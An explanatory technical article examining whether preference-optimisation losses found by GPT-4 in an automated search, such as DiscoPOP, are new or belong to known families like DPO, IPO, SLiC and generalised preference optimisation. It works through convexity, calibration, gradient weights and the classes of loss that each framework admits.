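# Are preference losses found by language models new, or members of known loss families?

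## What is a preference loss, and how does a language model search for one?

A preference loss is a formula for training a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. For each judgement, the formula gives a number that is high when the model favours the worse answer and low when it favours the better one. Training changes the model to reduce the average of these numbers. Developers use such losses late in training, once a model can produce fluent text and follow instructions.

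People wrote the best-known preference losses by hand. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4 write candidate losses as short Python functions. The researchers trained a model with each loss, reported its score back to GPT-4, and presented the best results as new algorithms. Four months earlier, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) had shown in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that several hand-written losses are a single formula with different curves plugged into it. This framework, called GPO, allows endlessly many other curves. A loss can therefore be absent from the literature and still belong to a known family, and it takes a little mathematics to check whether it does.

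### From two answers to one number

The data consist of preference pairs, each containing a prompt and two responses, one that a rater preferred (the chosen response) and one that the rater did not (the rejected response). The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, define it as a generative model that takes a prompt and returns an output or a probability distribution over outputs. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in turn, so the probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm of that probability is the sum of their logarithms. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy made before preference training.

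The older way to use preference pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers first fit a reward model, which gives each response y a score r(y), and then train the policy to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference model).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

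Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. They began from a known result, which is that this objective has an exact solution. Fix a prompt, and write π(y) for the policy's probability of response y and π₀(y) for the reference model's. The best policy is then

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

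where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In other words, the best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high reward, more steeply when β is small. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give a short proof. Divide the objective by β and rearrange, and what remains is log Z minus the KL divergence between the policy and the tilted distribution. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so no policy can beat the one that matches the tilted distribution exactly.

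Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z.

This looks useless at first, because Z is a sum over every response the model could possibly give. But Z depends only on the prompt. Write y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, subtract one reward from the other, and Z cancels:

r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) = β × ( log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] ).

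The expression in the large brackets is the log-ratio margin, ρ. It measures how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model. Multiplying ρ by β gives the scaled margin, x = βρ. Nearly everything that follows is about functions of x.

Strictly, the equation holds only for a policy that is already the best one for the reward r. Rafailov and colleagues apply it to the policy at any point in training, and treat β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] as the reward which that policy implies. They also prove that this loses no generality under mild assumptions, because every reward function is implied by some policy, up to a shift that leaves the preferences unchanged.

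If the policy has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, then ρ = log 2 − log ½ = log 4, or about 1.39. If it has instead halved the chosen response's probability and cut the rejected one's to an eighth, ρ is again log 4. The margin depends only on how the chosen response's probability has changed relative to the rejected one's, so the same ρ can occur whether the chosen response has become more likely or less likely.

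Typical values of ρ are larger than these. With β = 0.05, the value in the GPT-4 search, x reaches 1 only when ρ reaches 20, which means that the odds between the two responses have shifted by a factor of nearly 500 million. Small changes per token can produce a shift this large because log-probabilities add up over tokens. If each token of a 200-token chosen response becomes about 10 per cent more likely and the rejected response's probability does not change, ρ is close to 20.

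### Three losses and their curves

To turn the margin into a loss, Rafailov and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 account of paired comparisons. In this model the probability that a rater prefers y⁺ is 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the difference between the two rewards. Put x in place of d, take minus the logarithm of the probability, and the result is the loss of Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO:

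f(x) = log(1 + exp(−x)).

The substitution does not depend on that particular curve, and Tang and colleagues built on this fact. They treat reward learning as classification, where the task is to predict the winner of each pair. The sign of x is the prediction, and its size is the confidence. Statisticians have been designing classification losses for decades, and any of these losses can take x as its input. A margin loss is a loss that depends on each preference pair only through x, so it has the form f(x).

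Two other well-known methods fit the pattern. Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) uses the hinge loss of support vector machines, f(x) = max(0, 1 − x). Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) uses the squared loss, f(x) = (x − 1)². Here are the three losses for a pair the policy has moved in the wrong direction (x = −1), a pair it has not moved yet (x = 0), and a pair it has moved far in the right direction (x = 2).

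| Loss | f(x) | x = −1 | x = 0 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + exp(−x)) | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − x) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| IPO | (x − 1)² | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Every pair starts in the middle column, because the policy begins as a copy of the reference model. The losses differ on the right. DPO's loss keeps shrinking as x grows but never reaches zero, so the policy can always lower it by pushing the two responses further apart. SLiC's loss is exactly zero once x passes 1, and the pair then stops affecting training unless x falls back. IPO's loss rises again, and a pair at x = 2 has the same loss as a pair the policy has not moved.

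Training depends on the slope of these curves, not their height. At x = −1, 0 and 2, the slope of DPO's loss is about −0.73, −0.5 and −0.12, so training pushes the margin up most strongly for pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. At the same points, the hinge has slopes of −1, −1 and 0, and the squared loss has slopes of −4, −2 and +2. The positive slope at x = 2 means that training lowers the margin there.

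Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues wanted that pull because, if raters always prefer one of two responses, DPO drives the other's probability to zero however large β is, and the penalty for leaving the reference model no longer keeps the trained model close to it. In their example, where the two responses are equally likely under the reference model, DPO gives the preferred response a probability of 1, while IPO with a regularisation strength of 1 gives it about 0.62.

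The original SLiC loss, published in *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), has no reference model. It applies the hinge to the policy's own log-probabilities and adds a second term that keeps the policy close to a set of target texts. That hinge is zero for any pair the policy already ranks correctly by a wide enough gap, whereas max(0, 1 − x) equals 1 for every pair at the start of training. The version with x comes from *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which described DPO as logistic regression and SLiC as almost a support vector machine. Researchers were therefore interpreting preference losses as classification losses some months before GPO.

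IPO needs a smaller adjustment. Its original form pulls ρ towards 1/(2τ), where τ is IPO's symbol for the regularisation constant. Setting β = 2τ turns the loss into (x − 1)², up to a constant factor. With β = τ, the target is x = ½.

All three curves are convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the curve never passes below it. The squared loss is U-shaped, the hinge falls in a straight line and then stays flat, and DPO's loss falls and gradually levels off. A curve with a hump is not convex, because a line from one side of the hump to the other passes below the top. Convexity matters in GPO because Tang and colleagues regard these losses as convex substitutes for the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The 0-1 loss drops abruptly at x = 0 and is flat everywhere else, so it has no slope that training can use.

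### How GPT-4 searched

Lu and colleagues wrote a prompt that asked GPT-4 to act as a machine-learning researcher trying out losses. Each reply had to contain a thought, a name for the next loss, and its code. The first message also supplied code for four seed losses, each with a score out of 10 for the model trained with it: DPO (7.8875), the hinge (7.88125), the squared loss with its target at x = ½ (7.84), and a pairwise form of Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, or KTO (7.603). Unlike the other three, the KTO code uses averages over the whole batch of training pairs as well as the numbers for a single pair.

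From there the search ran in a loop. GPT-4 wrote a function in PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks, that took four log-probabilities, those of the chosen and rejected responses under both the policy and the reference model. A unit test checked, among other things, that the function returned one loss per pair. If the code failed, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again. If it passed, the researchers replaced DPO with it in an otherwise fixed recipe and trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma that had already learned to follow instructions. They kept β at 0.05 throughout. Each training run took about half an hour on eight Nvidia A100 chips.

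The trained model then answered the 80 multi-turn questions in MT-Bench, and GPT-4 graded its answers from 0 to 10. The average grade went back into the conversation as the "fitness" of the loss, with a request for another loss. GPT-4 thus both proposed the losses and graded the answers, but it saw only the answers when grading.

Lu and colleagues printed the log of one run, and most of its steps are ordinary. GPT-4 first tried DPO with a constant of 0.1 subtracted from ρ, an idea it took from support vector machines. This loss scored 7.71, and GPT-4 wrongly wrote in its next note that it had beaten the hinge and squared losses. GPT-4 then added the DPO and hinge losses, changed their proportions, squared the DPO loss, and tried a weighting scheme from object detection. A version with label smoothing (training towards slightly uncertain labels) failed the unit test, and the repaired version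 scored 6.425, far below DPO. The second proposal after that scored 7.94, better than any of the seeds, and Lu and colleagues included it in their published list.

In an earlier trial of the same loop on image classification, Lu and colleagues saw GPT-4 alternate between new ideas, tuning and combination. They interpret the search as composing concepts from the literature rather than drawing losses from it at random. The log supports this interpretation, as expected, since the prompt described GPT-4 as deeply familiar with classification losses and told it to "Be creative and reference prior literature when possible." Because the researchers asked for familiar parts, finding them in the output does not settle whether the assembled losses are new.

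After a search through about 100 candidates, Lu and colleagues published seven losses and called the algorithms "previously unknown". They gave one of them, the log-ratio modulated loss (LRML), a second name, DiscoPOP. *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the work, still presents DiscoPOP as an algorithm "discovered and written entirely by an LLM". *AutoPref* (2026), a later search for preference objectives in combinatorial optimisation, calls this kind of search loop a standard technique. But *DiscoGen* (2026) raises the question of whether agents that search for algorithms find new ones or reproduce the baselines and then adjust the settings.

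The way Lu and colleagues set up the problem raises doubt about whether DiscoPOP and the other six losses are new. They write the target of their search as a function f of βρ and credit Tang and colleagues with the observation that f can be any scalar loss function. If f really can be anything, the family already included every margin loss in February 2024, and a discovered loss is new only in that nobody had yet picked that curve. GPO proper admits only convex curves that slope downwards at x = 0, which would exclude DiscoPOP, since Lu and colleagues report that it is not convex. The code also allows more losses than the formula does, because a function that receives four log-probabilities need not reduce them to ρ. Whether a loss is new may well vary from one to the next, depending on what its code computes and which curves people had already tried.

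## Which losses do the hand-designed families admit?

Tang and colleagues give a general formula for GPO that admits more losses than their conditions on f do, and their table of examples includes a function that does not meet those conditions. Whether a loss belongs to GPO can therefore depend on which description one uses. Other frameworks admit different sets of losses.

### How a classification loss becomes a preference loss

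When reward learning is treated as classification, each pair of responses has the label +1 if the rater preferred the first and −1 if the rater preferred the second. The function f takes the product of this label and the classifier's output. This product is positive when the classifier's guess is right.

In principle the classifier could compare the two responses in any way. Tang and colleagues use the difference between two rewards, r(y₁) − r(y₂), because RLHF maximises a reward and so needs a single score for each response. Whatever f is, if raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce all three preferences. If the chosen response is always written first, the label drops out and the loss for a pair is f(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)). The last step is to replace the reward difference with x, as Rafailov and colleagues did for one particular f.

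DPO was attractive because it replaces two training steps with one, and Tang and colleagues prove that the general formula does too. Suppose a developer fits a reward model by minimising the average of f(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), then finds the best policy for that reward under the RLHF objective. Minimising the average of f(x) directly leads to the same policy. As in DPO, the proof uses the fact that a reward difference equals the scaled margin of the best policy for that reward. The two averages are therefore equal, and the reward that minimises one corresponds to the policy that minimises the other.

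This proof does not depend on the shape of f, but it assumes that a global minimum exists and that training reaches it. The DPO loss, for example, has no minimum when raters are unanimous.

Tang and colleagues require f to be convex with f′(0) < 0 to rule out losses that don't train the policy to favour the preferred response. Without these conditions, the recipe would accept f(x) = x², which gives a loss that is lowest when the policy matches the reference model, and f(x) = exp(x), which trains the policy to favour the rejected response.

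To see why this works, suppose that a fraction p of raters prefer y⁺ to y⁻. The pair then turns up in the data in both orders, and its expected loss is

C(x) = p f(x) + (1 − p) f(−x).

The slope of C at zero is (2p − 1) f′(0), which is negative if p is above one half. If f is convex, so is C, and a convex curve that is falling at zero has no lower point to the left. Any minimum must therefore be at a positive x, on the side of the majority.

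Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, call losses of this kind classification-calibrated. A loss qualifies if, for every p other than one half, the lowest expected loss over those x that are zero or have the wrong sign is strictly higher than the lowest over all x. For the exponential loss exp(−x) with p = 0.75, the lowest expected loss is 1 when x is zero or has the wrong sign, reached at x = 0, and about 0.87 over all x, reached at x ≈ 0.55. Convexity is not part of the definition, and Bartlett and colleagues deliberately avoid assuming it at the outset.

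### Six losses, one of them not convex

Tang and colleagues list six losses from the classification literature, three of which already had counterparts in preference training. The last column, added here, gives the x that minimizes C(x) when three in four raters prefer y⁺.

| Classification loss | f(x) | Preference method listed | Best x at p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−x)) | DPO | 1.10 |
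| Hinge | max(0, 1 − x) | SLiC | 1 |
| Squared | (x − 1)² | IPO | 0.5 |
| Exponential | exp(−x) | none | 0.55 |
| Truncated quadratic | (max(0, 1 − x))² | none | 0.5 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + exp(x))² | none | 1.10 |

The exponential loss comes from AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. The truncated quadratic is the squared loss with the part that rises beyond x = 1 set to zero.

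The Savage loss does not fit the definition. Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos derived it for data with outliers in *On the Design of Loss Functions for Classification* (2008), and they state that it "is not convex". Tang and colleagues nevertheless include it in a table they present as a list of convex losses.

The Savage loss is not convex. It is about 0.96 at x = −4, 0.78 at x = −2 and 0.25 at x = 0. A straight line between the two outer points has a height of 0.61 at x = −2, well below the curve, and a convex curve never rises above such a line. The loss equals s², where s = 1/(1 + exp(x)). Its second derivative with respect to x is 2s²(1 − s)(2 − 3s), which is negative when s exceeds 2/3, or equivalently when x is below −ln 2, about −0.69.

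The Savage loss's upper bound also shows that it is outside the convex margin class. A convex curve never drops below its tangent lines, so one that slopes downwards at zero must rise without limit towards the left, but the Savage loss never exceeds 1. The same argument excludes any loss that is bounded above on badly ranked pairs.

Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos wanted the Savage loss to have a ceiling. If a rater clicked the wrong button, the pair may have a large negative x even though the policy is right. At x = −4, DPO's loss has a slope of −0.98, close to its steepest, while the Savage loss has a slope of only −0.03. Their boosting algorithm based on the Savage loss generally had lower error than AdaBoost on ten standard datasets, at every level of outlier contamination they tried.

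DPO's loss is minus the logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability for y⁺, and the Savage loss is the squared distance between that probability and 1. Despite their different shapes, both have the lowest expected loss when the predicted probability equals p, so both rows of the table give x as 1.10, the logarithm of 3-to-1 odds. Non-convexity alone is a poor sign that a preference loss is new, since GPO's original table already included a non-convex loss.

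### What convexity was for

Bartlett and colleagues explain the appeal of convex losses as computational. If a classifier's output is linear in its parameters, a convex f makes the average loss convex in those parameters, so efficient algorithms can find the minimum. A language model's log-probabilities are not linear in its weights, so DPO training is non-convex even with a convex f and does not get this benefit.

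Convexity still guarantees calibration, but a loss f that never rises and slopes downwards at zero is calibrated even if it isn't convex. For any positive x, f(x) is smaller than f(−x). When p is above one half, C(x) gives f(x) the larger weight, so C(x) is below C(−x) and no negative margin can minimize C. Zero can't minimize it either, because C is falling there.

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) presents a hand-designed loss, −log[(exp(x) + a)/(exp(x) + 1)], with a proof that it is calibrated. Setting a = 0 gives DPO. For any a between 0 and 1, the loss decreases from an upper limit of −log a as x increases, so it is monotone but not convex.

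A calibration test can reject a bad curve, but passing it is little indication of how well a model will train. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) derives calibration for DPO as a standard consequence of older theory, assuming predictors that can take any value on each prompt and pair. Real networks do not have that freedom. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), minimising DPO-type losses over the kind of functions that neural networks represent does not guarantee a lower ranking error unless training also enforces a minimum gap between the two responses.

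### Wider families of curves

One framework that drops convexity starts from the theory of forecasting. A loss on probability forecasts is proper if a forecaster cannot lower the expected loss by reporting anything but the true probability. The logarithmic loss and the squared error are both proper. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Principled Foundations for Preference Optimization* (later retitled *DPO Unchained*) that the logarithmic loss underlies all three parts of DPO: the KL penalty, the curve that turns reward differences into choice probabilities, and the final loss. They then generalise each part separately.

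They allow any Bregman divergence, a measure of mismatch equal to the gap between a convex function and its tangent line, in place of the KL penalty. This changes the margin, because the log-ratios in ρ come from the KL penalty. They also replace the Bradley–Terry model with any increasing function F of the reward difference d for which F(d) + F(−d) is at most 1. Any shortfall from 1 is the probability that the rater declines to choose, an option that Bradley–Terry does not include.

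The result for the final loss bears most directly on f. Zhou and colleagues prove that for any strictly decreasing f, and any strictly increasing function that converts margins into probabilities, some proper loss on those probabilities reproduces f exactly. The theorem does not require f to be convex, but it excludes curves that turn upwards, and they name IPO as a method whose loss does so. Their table gives a version of the squared loss that stays flat once the margin passes its target. The hinge and the truncated quadratic also go flat, so they are not strictly decreasing, but they do belong to the monotone margin class, which requires only that f never rise.

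The theorem covers so many losses that membership carries little information. Someone can write down an arbitrary decreasing curve and afterwards find a proper loss and a model of human choice to justify it. The same framework also allows two common changes to the input of f, subtracting a constant from the margin and dividing each log-probability by the length of its response.

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, use Bregman divergences differently, and get a narrower family. They keep DPO's target and vary only the penalty for missing it. At DPO's optimum, the quantity R = exp(−x) equals (1 − p)/p, the odds that a rater prefers the response y⁻. Kim and colleagues choose a strictly convex function h and measure the mismatch between R and those odds with the Bregman divergence of h. Nobody knows the true odds for a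 single pair, but a rearrangement removes them and leaves a loss that depends on R alone:

h′(R)R − h(R) − h′(1/R).

Each h gives a different loss. All of them share DPO's optimal policy, provided the model is flexible enough, and all of them fall strictly as x grows. The family therefore belongs to the monotone margin class, and some of its members are not convex. One member, based on least squares, is exp(−2x) − 2exp(x) up to a constant. Above x ≈ 0.23 it is no longer convex and falls more and more steeply, so training pushes harder on pairs that the policy already ranks well. The Savage loss departs from convexity at the opposite end, at low x.

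The Savage loss is a member. Setting h(R) = 1/(2(1 + R)) in the formula gives the Savage loss minus a constant of one half. The exponential loss also appears. Kim and colleagues study a family with a tuning parameter λ and note that λ = −0.5 behaves much like DPO. With the scaling they recommend, that setting is exactly exp(−x/2), the exponential loss with β halved. IPO, the hinge and the truncated quadratic are not members, because no rescaling of β makes their best margins match the log-odds at every p. *BSO* (2026), a later method for safety training, builds on this family.

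*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets a looser boundary that includes both IPO and the Savage loss. It admits any smooth, quasi-convex f, meaning that the curve may fall, rise, or fall and then rise. The paper dismisses losses with several valleys as "nonsensical". This is a judgement about what is reasonable, not a theorem, and *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) repeats it.

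### Changing the margin instead of the curve

Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal (2024), in *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic*, hold f fixed, usually at DPO's logistic curve, and vary the quantity that goes into it.

They treat each probability that a model assigns as the chance that a yes-or-no statement is true, such as "the policy accepts y⁺". DPO's margin is the logarithm of a ratio,

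ρ = log( π(y⁺)π₀(y⁻) / [π(y⁻)π₀(y⁺)] ).

Each product is the probability that two independent statements both hold. The numerator represents "the policy accepts y⁺ and the reference model accepts y⁻", and the denominator represents "the policy accepts y⁻ and the reference model accepts y⁺". Replacing these with any other pair of logical formulas built from the same four statements gives another loss.

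Four statements, each true or false, give 2⁴ = 16 combinations. A logical formula is true in some of these combinations and false in the rest, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 distinct formulas. A loss needs one formula for the top of the ratio and one for the bottom, which makes 65,536² = 4,294,967,296 pairs, hence the figure of about 4.3 billion definable variants of DPO. Without a reference model there are only two statements, and the same calculation gives 256 pairs.

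Richardson and colleagues present the figure as an upper bound, since many of the pairs are useless or redundant. For example, when the two formulas are identical, the ratio is always 1 and the policy learns nothing. The bound also depends on the choice of statements. DPOP, a variant of DPO with an extra term for the chosen response, fits the scheme only after they add second copies of two predictions, which brings the number of statements to six and raises the bound to 4⁶⁴, a number with 39 digits.

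The 4.3 billion variants are different inputs to a single curve, f. The count leaves out other choices of f, and GPO allows infinitely many of those for its one input. Richardson and colleagues show that the formulas they find for DPO also describe IPO once the squared loss replaces the logistic one.

Many of these inputs carry information that x leaves out. ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) uses no reference model and compares odds, π/(1 − π), where π is a response's average probability per token. If the policy gives the two responses average probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, the ratio of probabilities is 2 and the ratio of odds is 6. At 0.02 and 0.01, the ratio of probabilities is still 2, but the ratio of odds is about 2.02. Any curve applied to the ratio of probabilities would give these two pairs the same loss, but ORPO gives them different losses.

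### Five classes of loss

The curve and its input can vary separately, so a useful classification has to specify both. In this table, SLiC means the version that applies the hinge to x.

| Class | Examples inside | Example outside |
|---|---|---|
| Convex margin class: f(x) is convex and slopes downwards at zero | DPO, SLiC, IPO, exponential, truncated quadratic | Savage |
| Monotone margin class: f(x) never rises | DPO, SLiC, exponential, truncated quadratic, Savage, all Bregman losses | IPO |
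| Any function of x | All of the above, and curves with several valleys | ORPO |
| Any function of one pair's log-probabilities | ORPO, DPOP | Pairwise KTO |
| Functions that also depend on other pairs | Pairwise KTO, β-DPO | |

The convex and monotone classes overlap, but neither contains the other. From the third row down, each class contains everything above it. Losses that divide by response length, such as ORPO, use the token counts of the two responses as well as their log-probabilities, but nothing from outside the pair. Pairwise KTO, one of the four seeds in the GPT-4 search, uses batch averages. Kim and colleagues describe β-DPO as adjusting β during training according to the margins of the preference pairs.

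Two tests on the code are enough to place most losses among the last three classes. The first is to add the same amount to the policy's log-probabilities for both responses, which leaves x unchanged. If the loss changes, it is not a function of x. The second is to replace the other pairs in the batch. If the loss for the original pair changes, it depends on more than that pair. Telling the first two classes apart requires checking the slope of f over the whole range of x, because a curve can be convex in one region and not in another.

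### Four meanings of "new"

The weakest claim of novelty is that nobody has published the formula, since the same loss can be written as many formulas. Adding a constant to f changes nothing in training. Multiplying f by a positive number has much the same effect as changing the learning rate, and stretching f along the x axis is the same as changing β. Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos wrote the Savage loss with 2x where Tang and colleagues have x, so their formulas differ only by a factor of two in β.

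A loss can also belong to a known family but be untried in preference training. In February 2024, Tang and colleagues knew of no preference method that used the exponential or truncated quadratic loss, although both were decades old or nearly so and their properties as classification losses were well understood. Training a language model with such a loss may produce a new result without requiring a new idea about losses.

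Calling a loss a non-member is more informative than calling it a member, but the claim is meaningless unless it specifies the family and the date. Of the convex and monotone margin classes, the Savage loss belongs only to the monotone one and IPO only to the convex one. A monotonically decreasing, non-convex loss fails GPO's conditions from February 2024 but meets those of Zhou and colleagues from July 2025.

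The most demanding claim is that a loss produces behaviour that no member of the family can produce. On a convex curve, the upward push on a pair's margin can weaken or reverse as x grows, but it cannot strengthen. On the Savage curve, it strengthens from 0.03 at x = −4 to 0.30 at x = −0.69, then weakens, which no convex f can match at any β. The non-convex region puts the loss outside the family, but it affects training only if some pairs fall there. At β = 0.05, that requires ρ below about −14.

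Early in training the differences between curves are smaller still. Tang and colleagues point out that any smooth f is approximately a parabola near x = 0, so training at first resembles IPO with β multiplied by f″(0)/|f′(0)|. That factor is one half for both DPO and the Savage loss, so the two start out almost identically once the learning rate compensates for the Savage curve's gentler slope. Changing the loss's input can make a difference from the first step. Every pair begins at x = 0, so any margin loss scales every pair's first update by the same factor, but a loss that uses the log-probabilities in some other way can treat two pairs differently.

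## When does mixing or reweighting known losses stay inside the family?

GPT-4 built most of its losses from older ones, and three of the seven that Lu and colleagues published show how this can affect whether a loss stays in the family. CELL (Combined Exponential + Logistic Loss) averages the exponential and logistic losses. PADLL (Performance Adaptive Decay Logistic Loss) multiplies the DPO loss by a factor that depends on the sign of the margin. AQL (Adaptive Quantile Loss) blends the DPO loss with the hinge loss, in proportions that shift as the margin grows. The older losses are all convex, but CELL is the only one of these three new losses that is also convex.

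### Mixing in constant proportions

Take two convex losses f and g and two constants a and b, neither of them negative. In symbols, the convexity of f means that, for any u and v and any t between 0 and 1,

f((1 − t)u + tv) ≤ (1 − t)f(u) + t f(v),

and the same holds for g. Multiply the inequality for f by a and the one for g by b, then add them. The result is the same inequality for af + bg, so the mixture is convex. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, list both steps, scaling by a non-negative number and adding, among the operations that preserve convexity. GPO's other condition also survives. The slope of the mixture at zero is af′(0) + bg′(0), which is negative if both slopes are negative and at least one of the constants is positive.

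CELL is the simplest case:

f(x) = 0.5 log(1 + exp(−x)) + 0.5 exp(−x).

CELL's slope at zero is −0.25 − 0.5 = −0.75. It is therefore an exact member of the convex margin class, though nobody had named it. A comment in GPT-4's code describes the 0.5 as tunable, and every other value from 0 to 1 gives another member. The table of losses that Tang and colleagues published already included both of the losses that CELL mixes.

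The monotone margin class is also closed under mixing, because a sum of non-increasing curves is non-increasing. In the Bregman family of Kim and colleagues, the formula is linear in the function h that defines each loss, so mixing two members gives a third, but only if both have the same optimal policy at the same β. The exponential loss meets this condition only after β is halved, and CELL mixes it with DPO without that change. As a result, CELL's optimal margin is about 0.6 times the log-odds of the raters' preference when they are almost evenly split, and the ratio falls towards one half as they approach unanimity. Because the ratio varies, no single rescaling of β can make CELL's optimum match DPO's at every preference probability p. An equal mixture of DPO and exp(−x/2) would have stayed in the Bregman family.

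### Every margin loss is a reweighted DPO

Comparing losses by their updates gives a more general view of what mixing does. Write σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) for the Bradley–Terry curve. By the chain rule, one step of gradient descent on f(x) moves the network's parameters in proportion to

−f′(x) · β · [∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁻)],

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to those parameters. The reference model drops out because it is frozen. The bracket is the direction that makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and it does not depend on f. The loss contributes only the number −f′(x).

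For DPO that number is σ(−x), as Rafailov and colleagues derived. It is the probability, according to the rewards that the policy implies, that a rater would have preferred the rejected response. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) gives the same derivation in terms of the margin. Dividing one number by the other gives the gradient weight, the factor by which a margin loss multiplies the DPO update:

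w(x) = −f′(x)/σ(−x) = −f′(x) · (1 + exp(x)).

For the exponential loss, −f′(x) is exp(−x), and multiplying by 1 + exp(x) gives a weight of 1 + exp(−x). CELL's weight is the average of this weight and DPO's, which is 1. The table gives the weights for the other cases, calculated the same way.

| Loss | w(x) | x = −1 | x = 0 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential | 1 + exp(−x) | 3.72 | 2 | 1.14 |
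| CELL | 1 + 0.5 exp(−x) | 2.36 | 1.5 | 1.07 |
| Hinge | 1 + exp(x) below x = 1, then 0 | 1.37 | 2 | 0 |
| Squared | 2(1 − x)(1 + exp(x)) | 5.47 | 4 | −16.78 |
| Savage | 2σ(x)σ(−x) | 0.39 | 0.5 | 0.21 |

The negative entry comes from the squared loss, which pulls a margin back down when it exceeds its target. The Savage loss is DPO with the most weight on pairs whose margin is near zero.

Differences between columns matter more than the overall size of a row, because a change of learning rate can undo a difference in size. Size still matters when researchers swap one loss for another without changing other settings. Kim and colleagues find preference training sensitive to its settings, so they divide one of their losses by a constant to make its weight at x = 0 match DPO's. Lu and colleagues kept DPO's settings for every candidate, so CELL's first gradient was 1.5 times as large as DPO's.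 Common optimisers cancel most of such a constant factor, but not the differences between pairs.

Those differences can change the direction training takes. Suppose a batch contains one pair at x = −1 and another at x = 2. DPO pushes about 6 times as hard on the first as on the second, CELL about 14 times, and the exponential loss about 20 times. The hinge ignores the second pair. Each loss that still pushes on a pair pushes it in the same direction, but the sum over the batch has a different direction for each loss. Kim and colleagues prove, for their own family, that the direction is the same for a single pair, and illustrate how it shifts for a batch.

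The identity also works in reverse. Multiplying any reasonable function w by −σ(−x) and integrating gives a margin loss with exactly that weight. Reweighting DPO by a function of the margin is therefore the same as choosing a curve f, so the complaint that a loss "only reweights a known one" applies equally to the hinge, the squared loss and every other margin loss, whoever wrote it. For x below 1, DPO is also a reweighted hinge.

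A familiar-looking weight also doesn't guarantee a usable loss. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version of DPO without the factor σ(−x) can cause the language model to degenerate. Removing that factor means training on f(x) = −x, a straight line that satisfies both of GPO's conditions because it is convex and slopes downwards at zero. The hinge is the same line shifted up by 1 and held at zero from where it reaches zero.

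Papers that introduce new objectives sometimes acknowledge that a gradient weight is weak evidence of novelty. *ξ-DPO* (2026) notes that gradient weighting is not unique to its objective, since SimPO, a method related to DPO that uses no reference model, also weights each pair by its current reward gap. ξ-DPO differs in measuring that gap relative to the size of the rewards. It therefore treats a pair with rewards of −1 and −3 the same as a pair with rewards of −10 and −30, even though the gaps are 2 and 20.

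*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) proposes a stricter test. Its algorithm, Opal, reduces preference objectives to a standard form and counts two as equivalent if their forms match. An objective can still be reduced if its weight depends only on the prompt. If the weight varies between pairs of responses to the same prompt, Gaikwad calls the objective irreducible and counts the weighting as a source of novelty. Gaikwad treats DPO's weighting as uniform, so the rule must cover only weights beyond those that come from the slope of f. Otherwise DPO would be irreducible too, because its update is larger for a badly ranked pair than for a well-ranked one, even when both pairs answer the same prompt. Read this way, the test is sensible, but it can establish novelty only when the weight depends on something other than x.

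### How fast a weight may grow

Every weight that depends on x gives a margin loss, but not always a convex one. A curve is convex when its slope never decreases. For a falling curve this means that it never gets steeper, and its steepness is w(x)σ(−x), or w(x)/(1 + exp(x)). So w may rise with the margin, but in proportional terms no faster than 1 + exp(x) does. As a condition on the derivative,

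w′(x) ≤ σ(x) · w(x).

The hinge rises exactly at this limit until x = 1, so it is a straight line there. The limit is tight for pairs that the policy ranks badly. The weight may grow by up to 50 per cent per unit of x at x = 0, but by less than 2 per cent at x = −4. The Savage loss exceeds the limit for all x below −ln 2, because its weight grows from almost zero.

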